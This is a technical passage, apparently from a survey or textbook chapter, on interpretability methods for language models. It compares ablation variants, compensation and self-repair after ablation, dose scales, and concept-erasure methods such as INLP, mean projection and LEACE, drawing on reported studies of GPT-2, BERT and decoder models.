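Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output on prompt *x*, *M*(*x*; *a*) is its output when the component is set to *a*, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the two outputs differ. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Like zero and the mean, the optimal constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the current prompt.

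On average, replacing a component's output with the optimal constant never does more damage than replacing it with zero, the mean or a resampled value. This is true by definition for zero and the mean, which are also constants. Resampling amounts to picking a constant at random for each prompt, and the average damage of many constants can't be lower than the damage of the best one. All of these methods delete all the information the component carried about the prompt, so if one of them does more damage than the optimal constant, the excess must come from spoofing.

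Li and Janson measured the excess on the task in which GPT-2 chooses between two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", it should continue with "John". They ablated each attention head and each MLP in turn. They also tried replacing a component's values with those from a matched prompt, which was identical except for random new names. The third column of the table gives, for the median component, the damage from the optimal constant as a share of the damage from each method. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts.

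| Replacement | What it may add | Optimal constant's damage as a share | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A value the component may never take | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | A blend that no prompt produces | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled value | Information about a different prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Value from a matched prompt | The wrong names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | Whatever the constant still suggests | 100% | 0.907 |

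For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, so by the argument above, roughly 89% of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. The correlation of 0.590 is a more serious problem because it means zero ablation also changes which components look important. Values from matched prompts do nearly as well as the optimal constant, since most of the sentence stays the same and little can conflict. However, someone has to construct the matched prompts for each task, and some tasks may have no suitable ones.

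The optimal constant is the same for every prompt, but it can still encode what most of the prompts have in common. If four fifths of the test sentences had singular subjects, the best constant might encode "singular". Most verbs would then stay correct, and the component would look less necessary than it is. Balancing the prompts reduces this risk. The experimenter also has to fit a new constant for each component and each set of prompts, so the mean is a reasonable choice for a first pass over a large model.

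### Ablating a direction

The same choice arises when the unit is a direction. If *u* is a unit vector, the dot product *h*·*u* is the embedding's coordinate along it. The edit sets this coordinate to a chosen value *m* and leaves everything perpendicular to *u* as it was:

$$h' = h - \big((h\cdot u) - m\big)\,u$$

For example, the embedding *h* = (5, 2) has coordinate 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6 along the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8). With *m* = 0, the edit subtracts 4.6 times *u* and gives (2.24, −1.68). If the average coordinate over the test prompts is 2, mean ablation uses *m* = 2, subtracts 2.6 times *u* and gives (3.44, −0.08). Both edits remove all differences between prompts along *u*, but mean ablation moves this embedding only a little over half as far.

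The edit changes both entries of the embedding, even though it concerns one property. Setting the first entry to zero instead would give (0, 2), whose coordinate along *u* is 1.6, about a third of the original. It would also change the coordinate perpendicular to *u* from 2.8 to −1.2. Individual entries of a layer embedding are therefore poor units for ablation, unless the property lies along one of them.

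The edit removes only what the model has written along *u* up to that layer. A later attention head can copy the property from another token and write it back. To keep the direction out of the computation, the experimenter has to repeat the edit at the other tokens and in every later layer. Even this may not remove the property, since a model may encode it along several directions.

### An edit that skips the rest of the model

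In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) ablated a direction in a one-layer transformer with 64-dimensional embeddings. The model was trained on strings that mix several kinds of bracket, and at each token it predicts which brackets may come next. A closing bracket is allowed only if a bracket of the same kind is open, so the model must track the number of open brackets of each kind, called the depth.

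Singh trained a linear probe to read the depth of one kind of bracket from the final embeddings, and took from its weights the single direction *w* along which the probe was most sensitive. The edit removed this direction by degrees:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(w\cdot h)\,w$$

When α = 1, this is the earlier formula with *m* = 0. In a model trained on six kinds of bracket, per-token accuracy fell as α rose, and the share of strings with no errors fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the model's internal computation depends on the representation of depth.

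The experiment doesn't establish that much, because the edited embeddings went straight to the decoder, the final matrix that converts embeddings into scores, without passing through the transformer's layer again. If *D* is the decoder's matrix, the edit changes the scores by exactly −α(*w*·*h*)*Dw*, which can be calculated from the weights and the original embeddings without intervening. The result shows that the decoder's scores depend on this direction. But the embedding must already contain the answer by that point, and a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth is above zero. The result would therefore be the same whether the attention heads and the MLP used depth to work out the answer or reached it some other way.

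Skipping the rest of the model also makes it impossible to see whether other components would compensate for the ablation. Singh takes the sharp collapse as a sign that the model has no alternative encoding, but this can hold only for what the decoder reads from the final embedding. Singh acknowledges that the transformer did not run again and proposes editing states in the middle of the network as future work.

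The collapse is also less dramatic than it looks, because a single wrong token makes a whole string count as wrong, and the strings run to 50 tokens. A model that got 90% of tokens right, with independent errors, would complete only 0.5% of 50-token strings without a mistake. Setting α = 0.5 halves the coordinate but removes no information, because a probe retrained on the halved values would read the depth as well as before. A drop in accuracy at that setting shows only that this decoder depends on the size of the coordinate.

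### When later components compensate

If the rest of the model runs after the ablation, later components receive a changed embedding and their own outputs change. An experimenter can detect this by comparing the component's direct contribution to the logit difference, calculated by multiplying its output by the final matrix, with how far the logit difference falls after the ablation. If a head directly contributes 2 but ablating it lowers the difference by only 1.2, changes in later components' outputs have made up the other 0.8.

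In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 chooses between two names. When they ablated the "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, a backup head took over part of the copying, and heads that normally work against the right name had less effect. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, and called it the Hydra effect. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, note that both groups discovered the compensating components by ablating first and then looking for what had changed.

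Both studies left open how common compensation is on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using the full range of text the models were trained on. They found compensation throughout, but later components did not fully restore the head's direct effect, and the amount of compensation varied greatly from prompt to prompt. On some prompts it overshot, and the model favoured the head's answer more strongly without the head.

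Part of the effect comes from the final layer normalisation. Suppose that, before this rescaling, the head contributes 2 to the logit difference and everything else contributes 4. If the rescaling divides by 2, the logit difference is 3. Without the head, the final embedding may be shorter, and the divisor might drop to 1.8. The logit difference is then 4 ÷ 1.8, or about 2.2, instead of the 2 that a constant divisor would give. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit difference by about 0.8 instead of 1, even though no other component changed its output.

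Rushing and Nanda trace another part of the recovery to small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of the head's contribution. They call this erasure. When the head is ablated, these neurons have less to erase, so they subtract less and the answer partly recovers. It is unclear why models do this. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that successive layers keep refining the same guess. If so, later layers would tend to correct any error, including one caused by an experimenter's edit.

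A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Ablating several components together can expose a backup if the experimenter already suspects which components to include. It also creates more opportunities for spoofing, because more of the model's state consists of replacement values.

### Standard ablations as doses

Ahmad and colleagues propose that most compensation comes from certain later units that always counteract a component in proportion to the strength of its signal, rather than from a reaction to damage. When the signal shrinks, so does the counteracting effect. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on only after damage, because both predict that the output will partly recover. A spaced series of edits that weaken the signal by different amounts can distinguish them, because a backup should stay flat until the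 signal falls below some level and then rise, while a proportional response should follow a straight line.

The series needs a scale. Take two prompts with opposite answers, and let the component's activation be *a*(*x*) on the first and *a*(*x′*) on the second. Ahmad and colleagues write *m* for the midpoint of the two activations (in the formula for ablating a direction, *m* was the replacement value) and Δ for *a*(*x′*) − *a*(*x*). Setting the component to a value *v* during the first prompt then gives a dose of

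$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component at its normal value, −1 gives it the value from the opposite prompt, and 0 sets it to the midpoint between them, which favours neither answer.

Suppose the activations are 4 and −2, so that *m* = 1 and Δ = −6. For the first prompt, zero ablation gives a dose of 2(1 − 0)/(−6) = −1/3, so the component pushes towards the wrong answer at a third of the strength it has on the opposite prompt. If the mean over the whole dataset is 2.5, mean ablation gives a dose of +1/2, which leaves half of the original signal in place. Neither ablation is neutral, because the neutral value for this pair is 1. For the second prompt, the signs reverse, so zero ablation leaves a third of the signal and mean ablation pushes towards the wrong answer.

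When the two activations are close together, the dose can become very large. If they are 4 and 3.6, then on a scale where 4 is +1 and 3.6 is −1, zero ablation is at −19, far outside anything the model produces on its own. Averaging over prompts hides these differences. With a balanced dataset, mean ablation is roughly neutral on average but not for individual pairs, and the dose from resampling depends on which prompt supplies the value.

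The scale makes Li and Janson's distinction more precise for a property with two values. Going from +1 to 0 deletes the component's signal about the answer, and going below 0 spoofs the opposite answer. Their optimal constant is still a different ideal from the midpoint, which varies from pair to pair and so preserves whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic. A constant discards that as well.

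### The straight-line result

To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues had four open models judge statements as true or false. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 9 billion weights. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, leaving 478 to 598 pairs. They measured the average logit of words such as "True" minus that of words such as "False", and reversed the subtraction for false statements.

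In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. In Llama it was a single neuron, and giving it the value from the partner statement cut a pair's combined margin from 7.78 to 3.67. These core neurons were the ones the researchers dosed.

They then chose later units whose response they could measure. Using the weights alone, before running any doses, they looked for neurons and other directions whose output raises or lowers the scores of words for truth and falsity. The core neurons could influence 81 of these units. To find what a unit *r* contributes at a given dose, the researchers recorded the margin with the core at that dose. They then ran the model again with *r* also set to its value on the partner statement, where the core had the mirror-image dose. The drop in the margin from the first run to the second is *r*'s contribution *E*, which is positive if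 *r* supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it. Both runs use the same core dose, so any shift it causes in the margin by other routes cancels out.

Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions were close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope γ is positive for units that pass on the core's signal and negative for "counterweights", which oppose it. Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the contributions at +1/2 and −1/2. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation (R²) at these held-out doses, depending on the model. The median error was 9% of a unit's range.

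This affects how much compensation an ordinary ablation appears to show. Suppose a counterweight contributes *E* = 0.2 − λ, where λ is the dose. In the normal run (λ = 1), it contributes −0.8, so it works against the verdict. Zero ablation at a dose of −1/3 moves its contribution to about +0.53, and an experimenter would report compensation of 1.33. Mean ablation at a dose of +1/2 moves it to −0.3, and the experimenter would report 0.5, even though the unit and its weights are the same. If doses differ this much between prompts, some of the variation that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair may come from the ablation method.

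The account also changes what an ablation measures. If later units always cancel 40% of what a head writes, the head's net influence on the output is 60% of its direct contribution, even when nothing is ablated. An ablation that lowers the logit difference by 60% of the direct contribution therefore measures the net influence correctly. If the later units instead compensated only when the head was ablated, the same result would underestimate how much the answer normally depends on the head.

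### How far the dose account reaches

The count of 68 includes every unit that responds reliably to the core, whether or not its response is linear. The held-out doses are better evidence of linearity, but they lie between doses the researchers had already fitted, where any smooth curve would be hard to distinguish from a line. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and add that including a curved term barely changed the slopes. The responses level off below −1. The line also needs separate starting values for true and false statements. With a single starting value, the predictions for Mistral at the held-out doses were worse than guessing the average.

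The weights support the claim that the opposition exists before any ablation. The more closely a unit's input weights align with what the core neuron writes, the steeper the unit's slope tends to be, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across all 81 units. The alignment predicts only the ranking of the slopes, not their signs. It also tracks the units' contributions in normal runs about equally well, so it isn't specific to how they respond to the dose.

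Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to the final rescaling, which seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's results on normalisation. But Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's value with one from a partner prompt, which need not shorten the embedding, whereas deleting a head's output often does. Rescaling could therefore matter more in ordinary ablations than in theirs.

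They also returned to the two-name task in GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the straight-line law, and all seven were counterweights. This supports their reading of the original finding but leaves the other three heads unexplained.

Everything else in the study comes from one task, in which one answer is read at a single token. The researchers selected units that write words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among them may be unusual. In models with two core neurons, low doses to both together moved the later units by more than the sum of the separate effects, which a simple linear response to each would not produce. The scale requires matched prompts with opposite answers, which are rare in open-ended writing.

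Where such pairs exist, an experimenter can calculate the dose for each prompt from activations recorded in unedited runs. If the doses vary widely, there is good reason to distrust the average effect and to repeat the ablation using each pair's own midpoint as the replacement value.

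## Removing one property from a layer's embedding

The formula for ablating a direction takes the direction as given. An experimenter who wants to know whether a model uses a property, such as a word's part of speech, first has to find the directions that carry it, and there may be dozens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a procedure that removes a property from one layer's embeddings, as if the model had forgotten it, and measures how much worse the model then performs:

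1. Train a probe to read the property from the embeddings. If it does no better than always guessing the most common value, stop.
2. Change the embeddings so that this probe fails.
3. Train a new probe on the changed embeddings. If it still beats guessing, go back to step 2.
4. Run the rest of the model from the changed embeddings.
5. Measure how far its performance falls.

The third step, the main addition to ordinary ablation, is needed because other directions may carry the same information.

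### Three ways to erase a property

Three methods are common for the second step. Each subtracts a multiple of a vector from the embedding, but they differ in which vector and multiple they use.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which uses linear probes to find the directions to remove. The experimenter trains a probe to predict the property, scales its weight vector to length 1 to get *w*, and zero-ablates the embedding *h* along *w*: *h′* = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*. The experimenter then trains a new probe on the result and repeats the process until new probes fail to predict the property. If the property has many values, each round removes up to one direction per value.

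Mean projection needs no probe. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, take the mean embedding of, say, plural nouns, subtract the mean for singular nouns, and remove the resulting vector δ:

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta\cdot h}{\delta\cdot\delta}\,\delta$$

Projecting out the difference between the two class means makes them equal. In tests on gender in word vectors, one such projection had the same effect as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

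LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the means equal, but with the smallest possible average squared change to the embeddings. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derive the general formula

$$h' = h - W^{+}PW(h-\mu)$$

Here μ is the mean of all embeddings. The matrix *W* rescales the space so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, *P* picks out the directions that vary with the property, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. For a property with two values, this simplifies to

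$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot(h-\mu)}{v\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad v=\Sigma^{+}\delta$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings and Σ⁺ its inverse (or pseudoinverse). LEACE thus subtracts a multiple of δ, like mean projection, but uses a different vector, *v*, to decide how much. If the embeddings have mean zero and their directions are already uncorrelated with equal variance, then *v* equals δ and the two methods coincide. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under the same conditions, steering a model by deleting a concept direction is also a special case of LEACE.

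Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with four embeddings of two numbers each. The property *Z* is +1 or −1. The first number is unrelated to *Z*, and the second is the first plus *Z*. The table adds the result of INLP's first round.

| *Z* | Original | INLP, first round | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
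| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The best linear probe subtracts the first number from the second, which gives *Z* exactly. Removing that direction puts all four points on a line, but a threshold on the line can still classify three of them correctly. INLP therefore needs a second round, which moves every point to (0, 0). This erases the first number, which is unrelated to *Z*, and raises the mean squared change to 3.

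The vector δ is (0, 2), so mean projection sets the second number to zero. LEACE sets it equal to the first number, which is the best estimate of the second without knowing *Z*. After either edit, points with opposite values of *Z* coincide, so no probe can distinguish them.

### What "no linear information left" means

Erasure rarely removes a property completely. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every value of the property has the same mean embedding. This holds for any convex loss function, including the cross-entropy that most probes minimise. Suppose the property is whether a noun is singular or plural. Because the loss is convex, a linear probe's average loss on plural nouns is at least its loss on the mean plural embedding, and the same is true for singular nouns. If the two means are equal, the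 probe gives the same output for both, so always guessing that output would do at least as well.

The guarantee does not cover accuracy. Suppose that along some direction every singular noun has the value 0, while 90% of plural nouns have 1 and the other 10% have −9. Both means are 0, but a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of the nouns correctly if half of them are plural. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly points out that a linear score can rank most plural nouns above most singular ones even when the means are equal. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its group.

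Nonlinear probes can recover much more than linear ones. Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors until a linear probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small network with one hidden layer still recovered it with 85.0% accuracy. After mean projection, the network's accuracy was 81.6%. The MLPs in a transformer are also nonlinear, so later layers might use information that a linear probe can't find. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone who lacks detailed knowledge of how the data arose can block every nonlinear probe without severely damaging the embedding.

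A property erased across a whole dataset can also remain readable within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a probe that can no longer read gender from a set of biographies overall but may still read it from those of nurses. Later layers may also restore an erased property. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. For these reasons, a model that performs normally after erasure may still use the property.

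### Two controls

If performance does fall, the edit may have removed something besides the property. Elazar and colleagues propose two controls for this.

As a control, the experimenter removes the same number of random directions from the embedding. If this harms the model's performance as much as removing the property's directions did, the original result is not evidence that the model uses the property.

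In the second control, the experimenter gives the model the true labels back. Elazar and colleagues did this by attaching 32 extra numbers to each erased embedding, with a different set for each value of the property, and fine-tuning the part of the model after the edit. If performance returns, the label is enough to make up for the damage; otherwise, the edit has removed something that the label cannot replace.

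The second control is hard to interpret because fine-tuning can improve performance for other reasons. When Elazar and colleagues attached the labels to intact embeddings and fine-tuned in the same way, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the original model's.

### The first results, on BERT

Elazar and colleagues studied BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. Its embeddings have 768 numbers. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so the unedited model was right about 94% of the time. They used INLP on the last layer and tested six grammatical and semantic properties, including dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, and entity labels, which mark names of people, places and other things.

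| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named-entity label | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
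| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 12.3%. INLP had deleted 738 of 768 dimensions, so little information could have survived either edit. The result for coarse part of speech is more convincing, because targeted removal lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with only 4 for random removal.

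The most surprising result was that removing phrase boundaries did not lower the model's accuracy, even though a probe could read them with about 85% accuracy, well above the 59% from guessing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in earlier layers. In a second experiment, they hid the word from the model, and removing phrase boundaries from the last layer then lowered the model's accuracy by about 1 point. Removing them from the middle layers had a larger effect.

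The researchers concluded that a probe's accuracy is a poor indication of whether the model uses a property. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property was close to zero. Six properties are few for estimating a correlation, and INLP removed over thirty times as many directions for some as for others, so the phrase boundary results are better evidence for the conclusion.

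When the word was hidden, removing coarse part of speech hurt BERT's accuracy most on grammatical words. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the inspected sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". These errors look like those of a model that has lost information about which kind of word belongs in a position, and they fit the hypothesis better than a fall in overall accuracy does.

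### The 2025 replication

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiments for three of the six properties and compared INLP with the two newer methods. The table shows how often BERT still predicted the right word when that word was visible.

| Method | Removal | Dependency label | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
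|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Targeted | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| INLP | Random | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | Targeted | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Mean projection | Random | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | Targeted | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| LEACE | Random | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, those two results are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more damage in every case, whether or not the word was hidden.

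In the INLP comparison for dependency labels, the control removed more than the edit it was supposed to match. It removed 779 random directions from a space with 768 dimensions. That many random directions almost certainly span the whole space, so BERT had to make its predictions from identical embeddings. The directions INLP learned from its probes overlapped, and removing them lowered the rank of the embeddings (the number of independent dimensions they vary along) by 629 out of 739. The control's failure shows only that INLP was too destructive to test whether BERT uses dependency labels.

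Haghighatkhah and colleagues had found signs of this problem in word vectors. When they added random projections after mean projection, they reproduced side effects that had looked like advantages of INLP. Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP lowered the rank by 360 and LEACE lowered it by 17, yet a probe could still beat guessing after INLP. LEACE did the most damage at layer 11, where Elazar and colleagues had found the largest effect with visible words. In this repetition, INLP's effect peaked at layer 6, but INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions, so it is hard to attribute that peak to part of speech.

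Mean projection and LEACE also support the claim that BERT's predictions depend on dependency labels and parts of speech, but they show much smaller effects than INLP. Removing dependency labels lowers accuracy by 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 87 with INLP. Fine-grained part of speech now has the largest effect of the three properties, at 29 points with mean projection and 23 with LEACE. With INLP, it passed the random-removal control in the original study but failed it in the replication, where INLP removed 765 directions instead of 585. Both newer methods aim to remove the same linear information, so mean projection probably does more damage because it changes the embedding more. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection because it takes less compute, but LEACE seems better for estimating the size of an effect.

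Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, so nobody has checked those results in the same way. The phrase-boundary result is fairly safe from this criticism, because unnecessary damage can make a harmless removal look harmful but is unlikely to hide a large effect. However, some nonlinear information may have remained, and Barez and colleagues note that redundant representations can also keep performance unchanged.

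The replication's second control is weaker evidence for the newer methods than it first appears. With true labels and fine-tuning, accuracy reached about 97% after mean projection or LEACE for all three properties, and 87% to 97% after INLP. But this test requires changing the model's final stage, and accuracy after that change was near zero before fine-tuning. For dependency labels after mean projection, it was 0.2%, compared with 79.5% when the original final stage was used with the same kind of erased embedding. Most of the recovery must therefore come from retraining, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the size of the gain.

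The researchers report a single run of each experiment, but say they repeated some and got similar numbers. They also counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning either alternative, so results from the older method are likely to keep appearing.

### Properties that go together

A more careful method does not help if the property is entangled with another one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use a property. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words such as "no" and "never", so the researchers trained it on examples that were all alike in whether they contained such words, which meant negation could not help it detect contradictions. They then used INLP to remove negation from its embeddings.

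Removing negation should have made no difference, but whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the probes' data, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation. Kumar and colleagues also prove that a probe trained to separate two groups by the widest margin can use a correlated feature even when the property's own features allow perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages the correlated feature too.

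Correlation also affects mean projection and LEACE, even though they don't rely on a trained probe. In the sentences with two nouns, such as "The boy with the keys", let *m* be the grammatical number of the subject and *p* that of the second noun, each +1 for singular and −1 for plural. Suppose the embedding encodes them as separate coordinates (*m*, *p*). The imaginary model uses only the subject, and its logit difference is 3*m*. Singular and plural are equally common for each noun, and the two nouns agree in 80% of the sentences used to fit the eraser.

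The mean embedding for a singular second noun is then (0.6, 1), because most of those sentences also have a singular subject. For a plural second noun it is (−0.6, −1). To make these means equal, LEACE has to change both coordinates, turning (*m*, *p*) into (*m* − 0.6*p*, 0). The logit difference falls from 3 to 1.2 for "The boy with the key" and rises from 3 to 4.8 for "The boy with the keys". Averaged over all the sentences, the preference for the right verb falls from 3 to 1.92, although the model never used the second noun. The first coordinate keeps its sign, so a probe for the subject's number would still be right every time, and its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

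Giving the labels back to the model would not reveal the problem either. A fine-tuned layer that receives *p* can add 0.6*p* to the first coordinate and recover *m* exactly. Performance would return in full, and the experimenter would take this as support for a false conclusion. Recovery after fine-tuning shows what a retrained model can do with the remaining information and the label, but not whether the original model used the property. Kumar and colleagues kept their classifiers frozen in the main experiments and treated retraining separately.

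This example can be fixed by choosing sentences in which the two nouns agree half the time. The means then differ only in the second coordinate, and LEACE leaves the subject's number unchanged. Kumar and colleagues' result fits this, since the classifier for contradictions stayed above chance only when its data had no correlation. Balancing is not always possible, because some properties are related, as a word's grammatical role is to its position in the sentence. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant that removes the linear information while preserving the embeddings' covariance with the labels of the main task. This protects the task, but in a test of whether the model uses the property, it might also preserve part of the effect the experimenter is trying to measure.

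### Erasure in decoder models

BERT fills in missing words using the rest of the sentence. Most current language models are decoders, like GPT-2, which predict the next token from the preceding text. Belrose and colleagues tested seven decoders with 160 million to 30 billion weights, from Meta's first LLaMA family and EleutherAI's Pythia family.

They removed part of speech at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, so that later layers could not restore it. Each edit changes the next layer's input, so they fitted the erasers in order from the first layer, passing the edited embeddings forward each time. INLP would be unusable here because its damage accumulates until the output is gibberish. LEACE can make embeddings longer, and at some layers of some models they grew without limit, so the researchers blended it with an orthogonal projection where necessary.

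Belrose and colleagues measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Removing part of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 in the LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, and from 0.62 to 3.20 in the Pythia model with 12 billion. Removing random directions instead gave losses of 0.69 and 0.63. SAL, an older method that is equivalent to mean projection for two-valued properties, raised the loss further in every model, to 3.24 and 4.69 in these two. They conclude that using SAL alone would have exaggerated the importance of part of speech.

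The LEACE results may also exaggerate how much the models rely on part of speech. A model that ignores context and predicts tokens only from their overall frequency would have a loss of 2.66 on the Pythia data. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models, including the 12-billion-parameter one, did worse than that. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than this baseline, so some of the damage probably has another source. Ordinary text may also never produce an embedding with no part of speech, which is one reason to compare erasure with edits that write in a different value.

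These models date from 2023, and part of speech is a very broad property. Belrose and colleagues asked for tests with much narrower ones. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain predictions in terms of concepts, includes such a test on a newer but small decoder, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers fine-tuned the model to detect diseases, used LEACE to erase a concept such as a symptom from the average of its token embeddings, and took the change in the prediction as the concept's effect. Because they averaged the embeddings first, the test covers only what the model does with the pooled embedding, not how its layers use the symptom while they process the text.

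## Writing a different value into a layer's embedding

Removing a property from an embedding should make the output worse, but so would unrelated damage to the embedding. A counterfactual edit, which writes in a different value of the property, should change the output in a specific way. If an experimenter changes the subject's number to plural in "The boy with the keys", the logit difference should fall from 3 to about −3. Unrelated damage might bring the difference close to 0, so that the model chooses the wrong verb about half the time, but it is unlikely to produce a strong preference for "lock" across many sentences. The prediction is even more specific when the model has dozens of possible answers and the edit should produce particular ones.

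### Editing through a probe

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used a probe to correct a model's state. Their model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time and carries a state forward. Probes showed that when the model chose the wrong verb form, its state had often already encoded the subject's grammatical number incorrectly when it processed the subject. The researchers therefore paused the model just after the subject, calculated how the probe's error depended on each value in the state, and moved the state a small step in the direction that reduced the error.

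The model then chose the right verb in 85.4% of ordinary sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of nonsense sentences with the same structure, up from 70.7%. Damage rarely improves accuracy, so this is good evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. But the sample was small. The first gain is only three sentences out of 41, and the second is 18 out of 369.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, took many such steps, until the probe's output matched a chosen analysis of the sentence. They gave BERT ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. Both analyses are valid, so these edits differ from adversarial attacks, which use tiny changes to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In many of the middle layers, editing the embeddings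 towards the first analysis made plural verbs more likely, as predicted.

Edits worked when the probe predicted the distance between two words in the sentence's tree diagram, but not when it predicted each word's depth in the same tree, although both kinds of probe were accurate. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, edits had no consistent effect with any probe. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this version may not use the syntactic information, but say they can't prove it.

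AlterRep, a method from Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, replaces the gradient steps with a single formula. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT represented the verb as inside the clause, it should choose "are". The researchers used INLP to find eight directions *w*ᵢ that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. Where INLP would delete the coordinates along these directions, AlterRep gives them all the same sign:

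$$h^{\text{in}} = h_0 + \alpha\sum_i |w_i\cdot h|\,w_i, \qquad h^{\text{out}} = h_0 - \alpha\sum_i |w_i\cdot h|\,w_i$$

Here *h*₀ is the embedding INLP would produce, and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 1, a coordinate on the wrong side moves to its mirror image, and one already on the intended side doesn't change. The main experiments used α = 4, which turns a coordinate of −2 into 8 or −8, depending on the intended side.

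In the middle layers of BERT-base, writing in "inside" raised the probability of the wrong verb from about 8% by up to 14 percentage points. Writing in "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but BERT had little room to improve. In sentences BERT had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered the probability of the wrong verb by up to 16 points.

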